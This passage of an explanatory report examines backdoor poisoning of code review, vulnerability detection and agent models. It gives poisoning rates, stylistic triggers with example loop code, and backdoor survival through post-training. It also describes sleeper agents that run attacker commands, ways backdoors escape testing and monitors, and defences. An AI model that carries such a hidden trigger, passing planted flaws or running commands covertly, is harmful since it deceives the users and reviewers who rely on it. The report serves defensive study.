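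The training settings also favoured the attacker. Training made ten passes through the data and updated the models' weights after every example. In a separate test with 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 5% when the weights were updated after every 32 examples instead.

An attacker can also make a small number of poisoned samples more effective by choosing them carefully. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the data for a model that detects defective code. For two triggers, randomly chosen samples raised the attack's success rate by 2.4 and 3.9 percentage points, while samples chosen by their scoring method raised it by 18.1 and 14.0 points.

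The number of poisoned examples generally predicts success better than their share of the training data, but no single number applies to every attack. Even attacks with similar payloads can require very different numbers. Boisvert and colleagues' agent leaked user data after training on 100 poisoned records, while Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 examples for a similar payload.

### Why studies disagree about later training

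Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave the Pythia model a backdoor that made it switch to German. When they continued its pretraining on clean text, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. They then imitated post-training by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which brought the success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples lowered the success rate below 30%.

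*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result for a backdoor that makes a chat model obey harmful requests. The researchers planted it by poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%), and it worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts. They then gave the model clean preference training, which teaches it to favour answers that people rated higher. The success rate fell to nearly zero in all four models they tested, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

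The backdoor was still present but dormant, at least in the larger models. Under one method of preference training, poisoning 5% of the preference data brought back an earlier backdoor but had almost no effect on a model without one. A developer who tests each stage of training separately could miss this interaction. But an attacker would have to poison two datasets, and an outsider is unlikely to have access to either.

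Hu and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, survived post-training. With the everyday trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload within 32 tries on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective because it taught the model the conversation format used in the test.

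In the best-known earlier result, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models to misbehave when they saw a cue such as a particular year in the prompt. As Souly and colleagues summarise it, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in text hidden from the user. The experiment shows that a backdoor can be hard to remove, but not that an outsider could plant one through web data, since the researchers planted these themselves.

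These results are easier to reconcile if the content of the later training matters more than the amount. English answers to German questions directly contradict a habit of switching to German, and harmlessness training contradicts obeying harmful requests. Hu and colleagues' clean data taught their agents to use the shell and refuse harmful requests, but probably contained nothing about what to do with an "anthropic" file path. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) fits this pattern. Souly and colleagues report that its gibberish backdoor survived post-training, while the one that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. *Sleeper Agents* fits less well because safety training failed to remove its backdoors, though the larger models may explain the difference.

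The studies disagree partly because they measure success differently. A test with one try per prompt would have given Hu and colleagues' rare trigger a success rate of 1.8%, and many researchers would describe that backdoor as nearly gone. The studies also use different amounts of poisoned data, and nobody has run these experiments on a model close to the size of today's leading ones. Hu and colleagues found that success rose with model size and expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

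Since post-training may leave a backdoor in place, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this, using a small classifier to screen every command and a language model that reads the conversation to judge the most suspicious ones. In a test on 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. All the malicious commands carried the same payload, so the test provides little evidence about other attacks. The monitor may also miss a model that writes a subtle flaw into a program or overlooks one during a review, because neither requires a dangerous command.

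## Does poisoning make AI code review and vulnerability detection untrustworthy?

A poisoned code reviewer can do damage by failing to report a flaw. Review tools often read code from strangers, so whoever poisoned the tool can also submit code that contains the trigger, an advantage attackers lacked in the autocomplete attacks.

### Detectors that pass defective code

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, planted this kind of backdoor in three models that label C functions as defective or sound. Their triggers are unusual ways of writing ordinary code. Take this loop, which adds up a list of numbers:

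```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { total += a[i]; }
```

A programmer could also write it like this:

```c
i = 0;
for (;;) { if (i >= n) break; total += a[i]; i++; }
```

Both versions do the same thing, and automatic formatters don't remove the difference. The second form appears in only 1.71% of the C code in The Stack, a large public collection of source code. A rare pattern makes a better trigger because few clean examples contradict the link the attacker wants the model to learn. When one trigger also appeared in 60% of the clean examples, the attack's average success rate fell below 50%.

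The poisoned examples pair code in the rare style with the label "sound". The training set had about 21,900 functions, so a poisoning rate of 1% meant roughly 219 of them. At that rate, the smallest model passed triggered code 70.46% of the time, rising to 93.17% at a rate of 5%. A detector gives one verdict per function, so these figures don't depend on repeated tries. This table shows the results for all three models with 10% of the data poisoned:

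| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy when clean | Accuracy after poisoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 63.61% | 63.04% | 95.50% |
| CodeT5 | 220 million | 60.50% | 61.14% | 95.50% |
| StarCoder | 3 billion | 61.02% | 61.48% | 96.45% |

An accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor, but these detectors are poor even without it. About 54% of the functions in the dataset are defective, so labeling every function defective would give about 54% accuracy. A model that has learned so little about real defects may be unusually easy to mislead with a stylistic cue. A modern language model that can explain why a line is unsafe might be harder to fool, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

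The exact success rates also deserve some caution. For CodeBERT, with the rewritten loop at a 1% poisoning rate, different tables in the paper give figures between 58.56% and 86.32%. The researchers also put the mislabelled examples into the dataset themselves. An outsider can publish code in a rare style, but doesn't normally decide whether a dataset builder labels it as sound.

Ye and colleagues tried four automatic methods of finding the poisoned examples. On CodeT5, the methods caught an average of 18.39% of them and wrongly flagged 8.74% of the clean ones. At those rates, in a dataset of 1,000 functions with 100 poisoned, they would catch about 18 poisoned functions and discard about 79 clean ones. Two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds, deciding by majority vote, did better but still found only 42% and 50% of the examples with stylistic triggers. They found 92% and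 100% of those with an older kind of trigger, code that never runs.

Rewriting code in a standard style can remove the trigger if that style excludes the attacker's chosen form. With 5% of the data poisoned, the rewritten-loop trigger worked 89.09% of the time. Forcing all such loops into another form cut this to 7.15%, while an unrelated style rule made almost no difference. Forcing every loop into the attacker's form raised it to 99.23%. The researchers also had ten language models rewrite poisoned samples, which removed the stylistic triggers in 48% to 77% of cases. A company could do the same to incoming code before review, but even the best model left the trigger in almost a quarter of samples.

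A detector can also miss a planted flaw without being poisoned, if the attacker disguises the flaw as CodeBreaker does.

### A repair model that misbehaves only on Linux code

Many security tools now propose fixes as well as reporting flaws, so a backdoor can affect the fix too. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes a test of this on five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. Mada works for AISLE, which has a commercial interest in making other people's models look risky because it sells an AI security platform to customers who want to run models on their own machines. The post ends by inviting readers to book a meeting.

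Mada fine-tuned each model to repair security flaws correctly in any project, and also to add a harmless line that prints "Hacked" in files from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Most runs used 2,500 training examples, 802 of which contained the extra line. The others included the same flaws and fixes in other C programs and other operating-system kernels, so that the model would learn to add the line only to Linux kernel files. Each model took 14 minutes to a few hours to train on one graphics processor, at a cost of about $30.

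All five models added the line every time on 613 prompts about Linux kernel files and never on 328 prompts about other code. They also made the correct repair in every case. The backdoor was clearly precise, although zero in 328 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 1% on other code.

It is less clear how well the models recognise Linux code. Mada had kept the files used in 463 of the kernel prompts out of training, but those prompts drew on only four files. The two sample patches in the post contain short functions that look invented for the test, under the names of real kernel files, so a model could have learned to respond to the file path alone.

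The extra line is also an easy payload because it's always the same and any reviewer who reads the patch can see it. Mada argues that an attacker could instead train a model to add complex vulnerabilities. That is plausible, but Tran and colleagues' style-triggered model, which had to write real flaws, was much less reliable.

In this model poisoning attack, nearly a third of the fine-tuning examples contained the payload. Mada suggests that a single compromised repository could be enough to poison a model, citing a test by Wang and colleagues with 20 poisoned samples, but their attack seldom worked on the full dataset.

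### Altering a downloadable model is cheap

Another demonstration supports Mada's point about cost. Katie Paxton-Fear backdoored an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100 (Priyadarshini, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, 2026). She teaches cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and is an advocate for Semgrep, a code-scanning company (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). According to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, which summarises coverage in The Register, she used ten training examples, and the backdoor allowed an attacker to run code remotely.

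Ten is far fewer than Pallakonda and colleagues needed, but they set a strict standard for success, and a demonstration can be convincing with much less.

An attacker may not need training examples. In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the network's small computing units. The technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining and makes the agent run the attacker's command when a trigger appears (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

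These prices cover only making the altered copy. The attacker still has to get a company to download it and build a security tool on it. The demonstrations provide little evidence about whether a stranger could do the same to a leading commercial model through public data.

### How much can clean results prove?

Mada's central claim is that users can't judge from clean-looking output whether someone has tampered with a model's weights. A company could test a backdoored model for months without getting a bad result.

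Good results do rule out a reliable backdoor in the situations the tests cover, so the claim is a little too strong. A single Linux kernel prompt would have exposed any of Mada's five models. Mada advises companies to test models in the settings attackers would most want to target. This works when the trigger is a particular setting, such as an important codebase, but is much less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary habit of style known only to the attacker.

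People who worry less point out that an attack succeeds only if the poisoned data gets into the tool's training set, the backdoor survives post-training, the trigger appears, and the bad result gets past every other check. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* argues that simple backdoors might not survive in products such as ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers do extensive safety training. It also quotes Anthropic's caution that the 250-document result may not extend to more complex behaviour, "such as backdooring code".

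How reassuring this is depends on how the company got its model. An attacker who publishes an altered copy avoids the first obstacle, getting into a dataset, and perhaps the second, surviving later training. An outsider trying to poison a large developer's hosted model faces all the obstacles. Survival is also less of an obstacle than Briefly suggests, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean post-training, although in small models. In code review, the third obstacle nearly disappears because the attacker can write the trigger into the submitted code.

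Prompt injection may be easier for an attacker than poisoning, though. Eric Rescorla (2026), a security engineer, notes in a draft on AI security policy that anyone who can give a model input can deliberately make it misbehave, and that nobody yet knows how to remove this risk entirely. A malicious contributor could therefore try putting instructions to the model in the submitted code. Poisoning takes more work and may fail, but if it succeeds, the submitted code doesn't need to contain suspicious instructions, and the same backdoor could work against every user of the tool.

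### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, to show why ordinary testing misses a backdoor like this. Suppose a company's code contains 1,000 accidental flaws and 5 that an attacker planted, and its review tool finds 80% of flaws of either kind. On average it would find:

*80% × 1,000 + 80% × 5 = 800 + 4 = 804*

Now suppose the tool has a backdoor that hides all the planted flaws:

*80% × 1,000 + 0% × 5 = 800 + 0 = 800*

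The company goes from catching four of the attacker's five flaws to catching none, but the share of all flaws found falls only from 80.0% to 79.6%. Even if the company knew about every flaw, it would be unlikely to notice the drop. If the tool finds each flaw independently, chance alone would typically change the number found by about 13 from one set of 1,000 flaws to another. A test that used only accidental flaws would show no change.

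Whether the tool is still worth using depends on its job. For a company that wants to fix its own programmers' mistakes, the tool still finds 800 flaws. The 200 accidental flaws it misses are probably a bigger danger to that company than the five planted ones, unless the planted ones are much more serious. A company that relies on the tool to stop malicious contributors has lost its protection against this attacker and can't tell this from its test results.

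A second reviewer helps a great deal if it is independent. One that also finds 80% of flaws, and has no backdoor, would catch four of the five planted flaws on average. Together the two would find 960 of the accidental ones if their mistakes were unrelated. In practice they would probably find fewer, because models tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

If both reviewers have the same backdoor, they again catch none of the planted flaws. If the chance of this is one in four, the expected number caught is three, but the actual number will be either about four or zero.

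Models from different companies can share a backdoor if they are trained on the same poisoned data. Ye and colleagues' triggers worked in three models with different designs, and Mada's method produced the same behaviour in models from four companies. In both cases the researchers fine-tuned the models directly on the poisoned data, so the chance of this happening through public pretraining data is unknown. Two review products may also run on the same underlying model, in which case buying both adds little protection.

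### Checking the model

Remedies for altered copies of models are further along than those for poisoned public data. A digital signature can show that a model file is the one its developer released, which would expose a copy altered afterwards, but it can't show that the developer's training data was clean. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an overview of attacks on AI agents, similarly notes that provenance records make a model's history more transparent but don't establish that the model behaves safely. Rescorla's advice is therefore about whom to trust. Running a model locally avoids sending code to a provider, but the model may still be malicious if an untrusted party trained it.

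Most scanners for model files look for malicious programs that run when someone loads the file, as *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains. A safer file format can prevent those programs, but neither measure addresses behaviour that the model has learned. CodeScan found poisoned code models without knowing their triggers, so *Model-as-a-Trojan* goes too far in arguing that nothing can tell a hidden conditional behaviour from any other capability until the trigger appears.

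Microsoft's scanner, announced in February, looks for learned behaviour. It checks open-weight models for three signs related to how a trigger affects a model's internal workings (The Hacker News, 2026). Microsoft built it to find model poisoning, so it suits a company about to download a model from an unfamiliar source. It needs the model's files, which customers of a hosted service don't have. Microsoft stresses its low false-positive rate, but a scanner that raises few false alarms can still miss many backdoors.

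The company's November work offers another check: its researchers found that frontier agents could identify the unusual weight edits behind their sleeper agent. But a change to fewer than ten neurons may be easier to spot than a backdoor learned during months of ordinary training. The company would also have to trust the agent doing the checking.

Mada recommends checking a model's internal activations for signs that it is about to misbehave, but the post gives no results for this. Activation-based methods did poorly in Ye and colleagues' tests, though those methods were sorting training examples, which is a different task from monitoring a model as it runs.

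### Checking the code

A company can also protect itself without finding out whether its model has a backdoor. Conventional static analysers aren't trained on data, so they can't share a language model's backdoor. They would probably catch a familiar mistake such as using ECB mode but could miss a new flaw that depends on how several parts of a program interact. A human reviewer can catch some of those flaws, but only by reading the whole patch. In Mada's test, a reviewer who checked only that the original flaw was gone would have approved every altered repair.

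Limiting what the tool can do also helps. A reviewer that only reads code and writes comments doesn't need passwords, network access or permission to run commands. Without them, a backdoor like the one in Microsoft's sleeper agent would have little access to exploit. These restrictions don't help when a reviewer fails to report a flaw, so code from untrusted contributors still needs a check that doesn't depend on the same model.
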